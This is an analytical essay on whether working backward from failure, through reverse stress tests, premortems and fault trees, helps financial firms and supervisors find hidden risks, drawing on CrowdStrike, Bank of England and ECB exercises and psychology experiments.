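On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers its software was meant to protect. The FCA's *CrowdStrike outage* reported that firms that had mapped their services could decide which to restore first, and that those with detailed maps of their suppliers quickly understood how exposed they were. Firms also benefited from having tested scenarios in which several services stopped at once. Nothing in this account suggests that they needed to predict a faulty update from a security company.

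The outage supports the idea, but it was a fairly mild test. The FCA found minimal consumer harm overall, so even poorly prepared firms may have coped. It gave no figures comparing firms with and without good maps, and it was judging the effect of its own rules. The outage was also a shared supplier's failure rather than an interaction failure, although the damage spread further when affected firms provided services to others.

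### When the backup fails too

A recovery plan depends on its substitutes, and these can fail together. In 2024, the FCA found that a few firms had left services off their lists because they expected competitors to look after the customers during an outage. That might work if only one firm's systems break down, but the competitors may use the same software or cloud provider.

A substitute can also run short because too many firms need it. Suppose the alternative payment system has room for 300,000 extra payments an hour. Each of ten banks needs to send it 100,000, so each concludes from its own test that the system has enough room. If the main system fails for everyone, the banks together need room for a million. Their tests make the fixed-reaction assumption again, this time about a backup system.

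Customers may turn to cash as a substitute during an outage. FStech's *FCA tells financial firms to increase operational resilience after CrowdStrike chaos* reports that withdrawals jumped at Link, the UK cash machine network, on the morning of the CrowdStrike outage. But cash machines need electricity and working networks, and they can run out of notes.

Defenders of the rules reply that careful mapping should reveal many shared dependencies. After the outage, some firms considered buying devices with different operating systems, so that one bad update could not stop all the devices. A bank can ask a supplier for a map of the supplier's resources, but the PRA does not always require this. Even a complete map would not show what the bank's competitors planned to use.

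The government has therefore given regulators power over some of the suppliers. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if disruption to its services could threaten UK financial stability or confidence in the financial system. Regulators can then gather information from the company, assess its resilience, and make and enforce rules for its critical services. The first four designations, of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle companies, took effect on 13 July 2026 (UK government, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*).

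Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reported five more designations on 17 November, bringing the total to nine. The five are BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. The regulators oversee only specific services at each company, and financial firms remain responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers.

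None of the nine critical third parties is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended in January that the government designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The gap matters more as financial firms buy more of their AI from outside suppliers. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found third-party AI in 53% of "high-materiality" systems, as Wraight (2026) reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*.

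Overseeing a supplier may make an outage less likely, but it does not show how the supplier's customers would cope with one. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes an exercise to examine this, launched in April 2026, in which a cloud provider's services fail. The findings are due in summer 2027, and a further test that year will include frontier AI.

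### Tolerances set one firm at a time

Each firm sets its own tolerance and makes its own plan, so the system could stop working even if every plan were sensible. The FPC's tolerance for payments is meant to prevent this by giving firms a common goal. The Bank of England's 2024 cyber stress test showed that firms were far from using it.

The test concerned settlement, the stage at which the buyer of a security pays and receives it. Banks and other firms modelled suspected, confirmed and longer-lasting versions of an attack on the accuracy of settlement records. Mackinnon and Benjamin reported that participants were good at modelling scenarios and planning their own recovery, but that most did not have a mature understanding of the FPC's tolerance or of how their decisions could destabilise the financial system.

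Some firms chose to process no transactions during the disruption, because that would leave less to sort out afterwards. Others thought the FCA's rules on treating customers fairly stopped them from prioritising the most important payments. Either choice makes sense for an individual firm, but customers who do not receive money they were counting on may have to sell assets quickly, spreading the disruption to markets that the attack did not affect. The FCA has since confirmed that prioritising payments that protect financial stability is unlikely to break its rules.

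Disconnection was a harder problem. A firm that cuts its links to an infected system protects itself and may protect others, but it can also disable the workarounds that would have kept payments moving. Participants acknowledged that getting independent assurance that it was safe to reconnect might take longer than their own tolerances and the FPC's allowed. A bank could therefore repair its systems quickly and still be unable to make payments because other firms were waiting for that assurance.

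This is an interaction failure, and the exercise found it by assuming that the disruption had happened and asking firms what they would do next. The exercise is better evidence for starting from the outcome than the CrowdStrike outage is. But an authority had to bring the firms' answers together. The firms offering credit in the test did not know enough about their customers' needs to be sure they could meet them in a longer incident.

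### Services that run but give wrong results

A payment system can keep running while it sends money to the wrong people. Critics can therefore argue that a tolerance measured in hours of downtime would miss this failure, and that AI systems make such failures more likely because they can give wrong answers without stopping.

The rules cover wrong results as well as outages. The PRA says that a service without sufficient integrity is outside its tolerance even if customers can still use it, and tells firms to test for loss of both integrity and availability. It also accepts that a firm may do less harm by suspending a service than by continuing with unreliable data.

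The Bank of England tested such a case in 2022. In the scenario, which Breeden and Mackinnon (2023) describe in *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test*, an attacker and a malicious insider changed payee details at two firms to redirect retail payments. Sending the payments by another route would not have helped until the firms had correct data. Breeden and Mackinnon urged firms to prepare tools for checking and repairing records, and ways to help customers in the meantime, such as emergency cash or larger overdrafts. The test also contributed to the FPC changing its tolerance to allow for cases where recovering by the end of the day would do more harm than waiting.

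However, the exercise began after the firms had detected the attack, and it deliberately left out the controls that might have caught it. With an AI system, detection may be the hardest part. Suppose the bank uses one to screen payments for fraud, and it starts wrongly blocking 2% of them, or 2,000 an hour. Every system is available, so a tolerance that counts only hours of downtime never applies. The bank would reach a limit of 20,000 wrongly blocked payments after ten hours, but it would know only if someone was checking enough decisions to notice the errors. A backup that uses the same model may block the same payments.

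### Scenarios return when firms design the tests

The tolerance applies whatever the cause, but firms still have to choose scenarios for the test. The rules require disruption that is "severe but plausible", which gives managers another chance to dismiss a harsh scenario as implausible. The PRA suggests looking at earlier incidents and near misses, but a firm that relies on past incidents may prepare for a repeat of the last one rather than for something new.

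Firms can reduce this problem by following the FCA's advice to remove more resources for longer, until they can no longer stay within their tolerance. For example, the bank might restore payments in two hours without its main data centre, in three without its fraud team and in seven without both. Its tolerance is five hours, so losing both is a minimal cut set. The bank has found this combination without deciding what could cause it, and can train a second fraud team elsewhere.

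This is a small reverse stress test that looks for missing resources instead of causes. The PRA expects firms to include scenarios in which they will exceed their tolerances, and HFW's *FCA publishes insights and observations on operational resilience a year on* lists such tests among the good practices the FCA praised in 2026. They would also be useful for the firms that claimed they could recover from anything. But the PRA does not expect firms to withstand every scenario they find. Some could not deliver their services without power or telecommunications, for instance, and their boards must then decide whether that is acceptable. Boards will find this hard to decide without some idea of how likely the loss is.

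The cause also affects how long recovery takes, because it changes how other firms respond. If a flood destroys a data centre, other banks have little reason to cut their connections to the bank that owns it. If hackers disable the same data centre, those banks may disconnect and stay disconnected for days. A test that specified only "data centre unavailable" would give the same recovery time for both.

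Mackinnon and Benjamin suggest varying a scenario to see how firms' responses change, for example by altering the length of the disruption, the time of day, the number of firms affected, the state of the markets or whether anyone has confirmed an attack. A bank could work through these variations without running a complete new test each time, but someone still has to imagine what the other firms would do in each one.

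## Whether people think of more causes when told the failure has happened

Someone has to think of the events in a fault tree, the rules in a model and the reactions of other firms in a recovery test. Supporters of backward searches expect people to think of new causes once they are told that the failure has happened. Sceptics expect people to list the familiar causes and perhaps a few more. In experiments, people give more reasons when an outcome is certain, but the main studies do not show that the extra reasons were new to everyone in the group.

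### The premortem and the 30% figure

Psychologists call imagining that an event has already occurred "prospective hindsight". Gary Klein, who studies how people make decisions, used it as the basis for a meeting technique called the premortem, which he described in Harvard Business Review (2007).

In *The premortem*, Collins describes a procedure in which the leader briefs a team on a plan, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down every reason they can think of, including any they would normally be too polite to mention. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one reason at a time until all the reasons are recorded. The manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan.

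Klein's article cited a single study, *Back to the Future* (1989) by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Klein, they found that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Later writers have often repeated the figure as a gain in ability.

Collins points out that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen, but that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington did not assess the quality of those reasons. The study therefore does not support the claim that people identified reasons "correctly". A team that would ordinarily list ten causes might list 13, but the extra three could be wrong, trivial or restatements of the first ten.

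Telling people that a project has failed makes the failure certain and has them look back on it from an imagined future. The gain seems to have come from the certainty. If so, a risk manager could get much the same benefit from saying "the bank will fail next March" as from saying "the bank failed last March".

There is less reason to expect a large effect from changing the tense. *Prototypical prospection* proposes that people imagine future events as more typical of their kind than past events, partly because real history constrains how they imagine the past. An invented failure has no real history, so moving it into the past may not make it any less typical. In *Temporal Perspective and Attributions*, people imagined succeeding or failing in the past, present or future, but the study measured the kind of cause they named, not how many they could think of.

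### What later tests measured

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem itself in 2010. They asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, each using one of five methods. Collins reports that imagining the plan had failed reduced students' confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. After the students thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. A drop in confidence is useful if people are too sure of themselves, but it does not show that they have found the plan's real faults.

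A smaller experiment helps to explain the drop. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, gave 53 students an imaginary email from their university telling them to change their passwords within five days because of a possible security breach. Some imagined that this plan had completely failed, some that it had completely succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. Hindsight alone was not enough to cause the drop, because the first two groups both looked back on a certain outcome, but only those who imagined failure lost significantly more confidence than the group with the unrelated task.

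In a second experiment with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between those who did a premortem alone and those who did one in a group, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference. The researchers had expected groups to do better, although an earlier review of brainstorming experiments had found that groups produce fewer unique ideas than individuals. The premortem may avoid losing some of those ideas by having people write alone before they talk.

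Imagining failure can also bias which causes people list. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) report four studies of 2,345 people, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined doing badly were less confident, especially compared with those who imagined doing well. But they blamed more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and did no more than the others to improve their results.

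These people were judging their own prospects, while Klein designed the premortem for teams reviewing a plan. Still, a bank's managers could easily make the same mistake by writing "market panic" and stopping there. In the example of ten banks that all sell the same bond, each bank's sale is part of the panic, and the only part that bank can directly change.

Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* reports the most relevant test for reverse stress testing, which examined whether a premortem could find unprecedented, potentially catastrophic risks better than brainstorming. According to Collins, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in random teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse, which sets off a weapon near its target, to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The plan came from a real project whose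 planners had missed some serious risks.

A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that the panel considered both creative and plausible, and more of the risks that the real planners had missed.

This is the best evidence for the advocates, because the experiment compared the teams' ideas with what had gone wrong. But 101 people make only 17 to 25 teams of that size, and all of them worked on the same scenario. The result also does not show whether a team worked out a missed risk together or one of its engineers already knew about it. The plausibility score could also penalise a new mechanism; at Moerdijk, for example, a panel of staff would probably have given the correct explanation a low score.

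### Speaking up and thinking of something new

Klein begins his Harvard Business Review article by observing that people are reluctant to voice doubts while a project is being planned. He did not claim that the premortem works by making people more inventive. In one of his examples, a team was writing software for military planners of air campaigns. During the premortem, someone who had said nothing until then pointed out that the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would solve the problem, but had been reluctant to mention it.

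McDermott (2023) saw Klein demonstrate this at a 2022 workshop. Klein gave the audience time to read the agenda and asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events.

A technique that gets people to say what they already know would still help a bank. In a premortem before 2008, traders might have heard that some retail lenders at their own banks had doubts about subprime mortgages. A premortem could also reveal a combination of weaknesses that nobody had examined, if one person knows that a credit product is weak and another knows that its insurer is.

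That benefit depends on who attends. Gallop's teams were made up of experienced managers and engineers, while the other tests used students or members of the public. None of these studies compared a team of similar specialists with a team drawn from different parts of an organisation or from different firms.

### The car that would not start

Sceptics can point to older experiments that Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein published in 1978 and described in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). They used a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". They asked students to imagine 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimate how many of the delays each branch had caused.

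Ninety-three students saw the full tree and put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". Another 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, to which the first group had attributed 39% of failures. If the second group had noticed what was missing, they should have put about 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put only 14% there.

A third group of 26 students saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The researchers also repeated the first comparison with mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

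| Participants | Branches removed | "All other" on the full tree | What it should have been | What they gave | Share of missing probability moved to "all other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

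Most of the missing probability went to the branches that were still visible. When the first three branches were removed, for example, students raised the battery's share from 26% to 43%.

Slovic and colleagues considered the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing probability, compared with 16% for the students on the same tree. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the shorter one, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

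Everyone in these experiments knew that the car had not started, yet many students who saw no battery branch seem to have given little thought to a flat battery, a well-known cause. Knowing that a failure has happened does not reliably bring other causes to mind when people have a tidy list in front of them. However, the researchers asked for estimates, not new causes, and people who had to write their own list might have remembered the battery.

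The "correct" figures also come from other participants' answers, not from repair records. The experiments therefore show that people's estimates depend on how the tree is drawn, but not which estimates were most accurate.

The same error could make a bank look safer than it is. The yearly chance that the hypothetical bank with three listed causes fails was 0.10% ÷ (1 − c), where c is the share of failures that come from something else. If c were really 46.8% but the board chose 14%, the board would estimate the risk at about 1 in 860 when it was about 1 in 530, and would wrongly conclude that the bank was within its limit of 1 in 800. In a second study, people who saw a shorter tree also gave a lower overall chance that the car would fail to start, so an incomplete list may lower the estimate of total risk even if nobody does this calculation.

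### Why the missing causes stay missing

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the low estimates:

- Availability: a cause that is not on the page comes to mind less easily, so it seems rarer, as old disasters do in disaster myopia.
- Ambiguity: people think of the cause but put it in another category. Someone who remembers a loose battery cable might count it as a fault in the starting system.
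- Credibility: people trust the designers of the tree to have included everything important, so they reasonably expect few failures to fall outside it.

The credibility explanation would have been the least worrying, because it would mean people were drawing a sensible conclusion from the list. Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and looked separately at how people thought of causes and how they sorted them. They found that credibility explained none of the underestimate, while availability was a broad problem and ambiguity added to it.

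This suggests that a firm may make it harder for people to think of other causes if it begins its annual reverse stress test by circulating last year's scenarios. It could instead ask everyone to write down causes first, as in a premortem, and then show them the old list to catch any they had forgotten.

Remembering a cause does not help people judge how much stress it takes to produce a failure. Slovic and colleagues describe a 1976 study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment would have to be before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it. Seven independent, well-calibrated experts would all miss only once in 128 tries. The engineers knew the outcome and the mechanism, as a firm often does in a reverse stress test, but still underestimated their uncertainty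 about the height.

Slovic and colleagues also list things that experts tend to overlook, and one of them comes close to an interaction failure. Dams and levees make people feel safe, so more people build on the flood plain. Floods become rarer, but each does so much more damage that the average yearly loss can rise. An engineer who worked back from a flooded town to a broken levee could miss this, because it depends on how residents respond to a levee that works. But this historical example was chosen in hindsight, so it does not show how often a backward search would miss such a response.

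### An experiment on interaction failures

A better experiment would distinguish causes that someone had kept quiet about from causes that the group discovered, and would include failures that no participant's firm could cause alone. Researchers could do both with a simulated market in which they know every firm's rules and can check any proposed cause by simulating it.

First, each participant would study the market and privately list possible causes of a collapse. They would be paid for every cause that worked in the simulation, which would give them a reason to reveal what they knew. Researchers would then form teams and assign each one at random to one of two questions: what could make the market fail, or what made it fail, given that it has. Afterwards they would count the working causes each team named that no member had listed beforehand, and record separately those that depended on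 firms reacting to one another. They would also count false alarms, since a team could otherwise score well by listing everything.

If the advocates are right, teams told that the market had failed would find more new interaction failures than the other teams. If the premortem mainly helps people speak up, most of its advantage would disappear, because the payments would already have led people to share what they knew. Researchers could also show some teams the other firms' rules. If those teams did much better with either question, the main obstacle would be missing information about other firms.

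The experiment would need to be much larger than Gallop's. Suppose that 20% of teams find a particular interaction failure when asked the ordinary question, and 40% find it when told that failure is certain. Researchers would need about 80 teams for each version of the question, or roughly 800 people in teams of five, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing the effect of information about other firms, or of mixed expertise, would require more teams.

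## What supervisors found when banks ran reverse stress tests

UK banks have had to run reverse stress tests since 2010, and international and European supervisors have reviewed such tests several times. Supervisors have usually published how many banks ran the test and what outcome the banks started from, but much less about whether anyone learned from it. The fullest account comes from an exercise that the European Central Bank (ECB) ran with 110 banks in 2026. Its clearest evidence of an interaction problem came from comparing the banks' plans, which no single bank could have done.

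### The first tests and a survey of 54 banks

In 2011 the Financial Services Authority told firms that it might compare their submissions to find shared causes of failure, such as a common supplier. One firm might rank that supplier's failure low, but a supervisor who saw it on ten firms' lists would take it more seriously. The regulator did not commit to making this comparison. To find interaction failures, it would also have had to compare what firms planned to do under stress.

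Before making the rule, the Financial Services Authority surveyed firms about its likely costs. Several thought reverse tests would add nothing to their IT costs, so they seem to have expected to use the tools they already had. The regulator agreed that the tests should build on existing stress tests. This kept the requirement cheap, but a firm that reuses its forward models considers the same risks as before.

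In 2011 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision checked how its members were applying its 2009 stress testing principles. Its *Peer review of supervisory authorities' implementation of stress testing principles* (2012) reported that countries were at varying stages. The review concentrated on principles 16 to 21, which are addressed to supervisors. It therefore did not focus on principle 9, which is addressed to banks and contains the claim that reverse stress tests would uncover hidden risks and interactions.

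The European Banking Authority (EBA) is an EU agency that writes guidelines for national supervisors. For its review, the EBA (2013) asked 30 national authorities 34 questions about stress testing, including reverse testing, and visited six of the authorities. Very few required reverse tests. Those that did often used them for recovery and resolution planning, which prepares for restoring a bank in serious trouble or winding it down. The EBA considered this useful but said it served a different purpose. Recovery planners need a crisis severe enough to test their remedies, but it can be one they already know about.

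Only a third of the authorities took full account of banks' reverse stress tests in their regular reviews, and some ignored them. If a bank discovered something important in 2012, its supervisor could easily have missed it.

The Basel Committee's 2016 survey of 54 banks gives the share that ran reverse stress tests as two-thirds in its summary and nearly three-quarters in its main text. The Committee found the higher figure surprising because few supervisors ran or required such tests. Banks that run the tests without being required to presumably find them useful, but the Committee did not report any discoveries from them.

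It did describe how one bank searched. The bank takes each type of risk it considers material and works out how far the relevant factors would have to move to breach its minimum capital requirement. It then weights these movements by their importance to its business, combines them, and asks what events could produce the combination. This could well reveal a combination the bank had not examined. But the search starts from the bank's list of material risks, so a risk missing from the list is included only if someone thinks of it in the final discussion.

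The Basel Committee also asked banks to pick the five main uses of their stress test results, counting both forward and reverse tests. Nearly all banks (96%) picked business and capital planning, and 85% picked regulatory compliance, but only 36% picked identifying risks. The other banks may still have discovered risks through their tests, since each could give only five answers.

### What 37 banks treated as failure

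The ECB, which directly supervises the euro area's most significant banks, reviewed the documents that 37 of them submitted in April 2019 on how they judged their own need for capital (ECB, 2020). All but two of the banks ran reverse stress tests.

Most banks, 22 of them, started from a breach of the minimum capital requirement that supervisors had set for them. Only two started from a breach of their management buffer, the extra capital a bank holds to keep operating normally. The ECB thought the minimum was too low a starting point, because a bank's business can become unviable well above it. A bank that searches only for losses large enough to breach the minimum may overlook a smaller loss that would already scare off its lenders.

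Regulatory ratios can also leave out a loss, for example when a bank values a bond at what it paid even though the market price has fallen. The ECB noted that many banks had got into trouble because their economic value fell rather than because of their regulatory ratios, yet only 11 of the 37 ran a reverse test based on economic value.

The banks' forward tests fit the claim that bankers choose mild scenarios when they design their own. In the harshest scenario each bank designed, the CET1 ratio fell by an average of 3.3 percentage points. For the same banks, it fell by 4.8 points in the 2018 EU-wide test, which used a common scenario. Part of the gap comes from the EU-wide test's stricter calculation rules, so it does not measure the bankers' optimism exactly.

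Many of the banks were also poorly prepared to find new threats. Twelve had no documented process for spotting them, and almost half did not systematically look for dangerous concentrations spanning different types of risk. A bank that never looks across risk types is unlikely to find a combination that spans them, whether it starts from a scenario or from its own failure.

The ECB also found that many banks drew no conclusions from their stress tests, including reverse tests, and that only a small number used them to develop management actions. More banks would probably have responded if the tests had often produced alarming discoveries. But the ECB worked from documents, so it could have missed changes that nobody wrote down.

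The ECB did praise some banks for treating the reverse test as more than "a mathematical exercise" in which analysts push one factor until capital runs out. Staff at these banks discussed which weaknesses could plausibly combine to end the business, and what to do about them. The ECB also praised a 12-month scenario that covered capital and cash together, including how trouble with one could alarm people about the other. It did not describe any particular weakness that banks had found through these discussions.

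### The task the ECB set in 2026

In November 2025 the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the ECB was planning a reverse stress test of geopolitical risk because such risks are unpredictable. The ECB formally announced the test on 12 December, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB to conduct reverse geopolitical risk stress test* (2025). The ECB (2026) published the results on 31 July 2026.

Each of the 110 banks had to design a geopolitical scenario that would reduce its CET1 ratio by at least 300 basis points (three percentage points). The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) explains that this target was slightly harsher than the median fall of about 2.25 to 2.5 points in years when a national banking sector in the EU lost capital, based on the past 15 to 20 years. Around a fifth of the banks chose a target above three points.

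A fall of three percentage points would not necessarily cause a bank to fail. It would take the hypothetical bank's ratio from 10% to 7%, still above the 6% hurdle rate. Banks therefore had to identify what could cause a severe loss, but could do so without considering what would make them fail.

Banks could assume that central banks would change interest rates, but not that governments would provide any support beyond what they had already approved. This ruled out the rescue that the banker in Haldane's story had counted on.

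### Many triggers, few kinds of loss

Banks could combine up to five triggers in one scenario. The most common were military conflicts, supply chain and energy disruptions, economic sanctions, falling confidence, political instability and cyberattacks. Among specific conflicts, banks often named an escalation of the war in Ukraine, a breakdown in trade between China and the US, and tensions in the Taiwan Strait.

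The ECB took this wide range as a sign that the exercise had been useful. But 110 banks could also produce a wide range if each wrote down its most obvious worry. A bank that lends to exporters would choose tariffs, and one with borrowers near Ukraine would choose the war. Each scenario could be sensible and different from the others, but already familiar to the bank that wrote it.

The scenarios varied much less in how they reduced capital. The ECB could sort them into recessions and stagflations (weak growth with high inflation), with interest rates either rising or falling. In most, banks lost capital in ways bankers know well, mainly because borrowers defaulted or the banks earned less interest. Banks with large trading businesses also lost fees and trading income, which are equally familiar losses.

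Some banks had trouble translating their scenarios into losses. In a few cases, the ECB could see no clear link between a bank's simulation and the loans most exposed to geopolitical trouble. In other banks' models, loan losses responded far too strongly or too weakly to the economy, or wrongly fell under stress.

The size of the shocks may be more revealing than the stories behind them. Some banks needed much harsher conditions than others to lose three points. The ECB says these banks may be safer, or their models may not react enough to bad conditions. In the two-shock example, the bank looked safer than it was because its model left out the interaction between interest rates and house prices. If two banks with similar loans need very different shocks to lose the same share of their capital, one bank's model may lack an interaction that the other's includes, and a supervisor with both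 submissions can look for it.

### The Strait of Hormuz

About a quarter of the banks named a conflict in the Middle East, including a closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow route tankers take out of the Persian Gulf. A war in Iran that affected the world economy in 2026 soon tested the exercise. Pielichata (2026), in *Crisis?*, faulted the exercise for missing the danger in the strait and reported that some banks had focused mainly on tariffs.

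The criticism is a little unfair, because the ECB had asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to its own business, not the most likely one. A bank with few borrowers who depend on Gulf oil could reasonably have chosen a different scenario, and others may have included an energy shock without naming the strait.

The quarter of banks that did name it do not prove much either. The ECB gave no date for the submissions, so some of these banks may have been describing events already in the news. Even those that wrote early would not have discovered a new mechanism, because governments and oil traders have worried about the strait for decades. They would deserve credit for taking a known danger seriously at the right time, which is still useful to a bank.

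### Less capital, but nobody takes fright

The banks were weakest at connecting a loss of capital with a loss of cash. The liquidity coverage ratio divides a bank's cash and easily sold assets by the net amount it would have to pay out in 30 days of stress, and regulators require at least 100%. In the banks' scenarios, the median ratio fell from 186% to 163% over a year, so the typical bank remained far above the minimum despite a loss as bad as those in past crises.

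Several banks projected no meaningful strain on their liquidity. Some also showed little or no change in their foreign-currency liquidity, although a bank that borrows dollars short-term relies on other institutions to keep lending. But a few banks reported foreign-currency ratios below 100%.

The ECB considered the response too muted, since capital and cash problems had occurred together in past crises. A muted response may be defensible for a bank that starts with plenty of capital, because it may still look sound after losing three points and its depositors may stay. But capital losses lead to cash shortages when depositors and other banks see the losses, and the depositors withdraw their money and the banks stop lending. A bank that leaves out those reactions is making the fixed-reaction assumption, and it omits the loss of confidence that the UK regulator had put at the centre of business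 failure.

Supervisors had known about this gap for years. In the 2016 survey, the Basel Committee found that only about 20% of banks fully integrated their capital and liquidity tests or regularly ran them together. The ECB reported that in the 2019 documents, eight of 37 banks did not consider the connection between capital and liquidity at all, and only nine had a well-developed way of doing so. In 2026 the ECB still judged that many banks did not capture this connection well. Starting from a large capital loss had not led these banks to identify it.

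### Cyberattacks on 86 lists

The ECB also asked which operational problems might accompany each scenario. Eighty-six banks listed cyberattacks, and 57 ranked them first. Failures at outside service providers came next, with 44 mentions, while internal fraud and damage to buildings or equipment had ten each.

Several of the 24 banks that left cyberattacks off this list had imagined such attacks on power grids or other outside infrastructure, but counted the effects as loan losses.

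So much agreement suggests that banks were repeating a risk that was already widely discussed. They also did not have to work backward to find these problems, because the ECB excluded operational losses from the three-point target. A bank could list "cyberattack" without explaining how an attack would drain its capital or how other banks would respond.

### Rescue plans that overlap

After reaching the target, each bank described the management actions it would take. Where banks estimated the effects, their actions made up for a material share of the lost capital. The ECB found most plans reasonable when it considered each bank alone, then counted how many banks planned the same thing:

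| Planned action | Share of banks |
|---|---|
| Improve IT resilience or recovery from cyberattacks | 74% |
| Suspend or cut dividends and other payouts | 59% |
| Reduce or stop new business | 50% |
| Tighten lending standards | 47% |
| Use hedges | 44% |
| Sell portfolios or other assets | 40% |
| Reprice deposits or loans | 39% |
| Issue shares or obtain new capital | 22% |

The ECB warned that such actions could become less effective if many banks took them at once. It considered some plans, such as selling loans at ambitious prices or raising capital in a bad market, too optimistic for a system-wide crisis.

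Overlap is sometimes harmless. If three-quarters of banks improve their IT systems, they do not interfere with one another and may even protect one another. But the 40% that planned asset sales amount to 44 banks, and their sales could push down the prices of one another's assets, as happened when the ten banks all sold the same bond.

Cutting lending could cause a similar problem. A company often repays one loan by taking out another. If its bank has stopped lending, it can try another, but it may default if half the banks have cut back and many have tightened their standards. Loan defaults were one of the main ways banks lost capital in their scenarios, so these plans could add to the losses they were meant to repair.

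The supervisor's comparison of the banks' answers provided the best evidence in the record of an interaction problem. The Basel Committee had warned banks about this problem in 2009, and the 2026 exercise added figures for how many banks planned the same steps.

The figures don't show how much damage the overlap would do, because the ECB did not publish what the banks would sell, how much of it, or to whom. One bank might plan to sell German property loans and another Spanish car loans, to different buyers. The ECB also did not report a second round, like the Bank of England's, in which banks could revise their plans.

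Fixing the loss stopped banks from choosing a mild one, but it may also have shifted their optimism to other assumptions. They could still assume that buyers would pay well, that their liquidity would hold up and that they could keep expanding, and the ECB found examples of all three. Banks had some reason to look well prepared, because supervisors may consider poor-quality work when setting a bank's capital requirement.

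### Discoveries that may be out of sight

None of the published reviews describes a cause of failure that was unknown to the bank before its reverse test. This is weak evidence that banks found none. The ECB published combined results and raised individual weaknesses with the banks concerned, and a bank that had discovered a way for lenders to ruin it would have little reason to publicize it. Public summaries would probably look much the same if five of the 110 banks had made important discoveries.

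The ECB writes that each scenario narrative offered specific insights into banks' vulnerabilities, but it does not say whether those insights were new to the bank, the supervisor or anyone else. A scenario can still be useful if it persuades a board to act on a danger that its risk managers already understood.

### Records that would settle the question

Supervisors could learn much more from documents they already have. The 2026 exercise replaced the reverse test banks would otherwise have submitted that year, so the ECB should have earlier tests from many of the same banks. Reviewers could compare each bank's 2026 scenario with its previous tests and its list of known risks. They could then count the new causes, new combinations and new reactions by other firms separately, and publish the totals without naming any bank.

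They would need the date of each document to distinguish risks the banks discovered from risks already in the news. They would also need a comparison group, because any new exercise might produce new ideas. In a future exercise, the ECB could randomly assign half the banks to start from a fixed loss and the other half to design a severe scenario in the usual way, giving both groups the same amount of time.

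The pooled lists could also give a rough idea of how many causes the banks had left out. I. J. Good published a method in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Suppose 110 banks each name five causes, which makes 550 mentions, and 22 of the causes appear only once. The chance that the next cause a similar bank names will be new to the list is then about

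22 ÷ 550 = 4%

The method assumes that banks choose their causes independently, but they read the same news and hire the same consultants, so the estimate could be too low. The estimate also covers only causes that some bank would eventually name, which leaves out mechanisms nobody has conceived.

The most useful records for studying interaction failures would be the details of what each bank would sell under its rescue plan, how much, at what price and to whom. The ECB could add up the planned sales of each type of asset and compare them with what the expected buyers could afford. Some of those buyers may be banks that plan to sell the same assets.

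## Whether a backward search would have found the 2022 UK pension fund crisis

In September 2022, many UK pension funds had to sell the same government bonds within days of one another, and the Bank of England bought bonds to stop falling prices from forcing further sales. The crisis is a good test case for backward searches because officials had examined these funds four years earlier and simple arithmetic shows how large a shock the funds could withstand.

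### Gilts, pensions and borrowed money

When investors demand a higher yield on UK government bonds (gilts), their price falls. A gilt that pays £100 in 20 years costs about £46 when the yield is 4% and about £38 when it is 5%.

The cost of a pension promise moves in the same way. A defined benefit scheme promises pensions based on salary and length of service, and it needs less money today to pay them if its investments can earn more. Changes in interest rates have little effect on the finances of a scheme with enough long-dated gilts, because the value of its assets and the cost of its promises rise and fall together.

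Many schemes could not afford that many gilts. *With leverage comes responsibility* (Hall, 2023) describes a small scheme that has £150 but needs £200 of gilts. It puts £100 into an LDI fund, which borrows another £100 and buys £200 of gilts. The scheme invests its remaining £50 in riskier assets, hoping to earn enough to close the gap.

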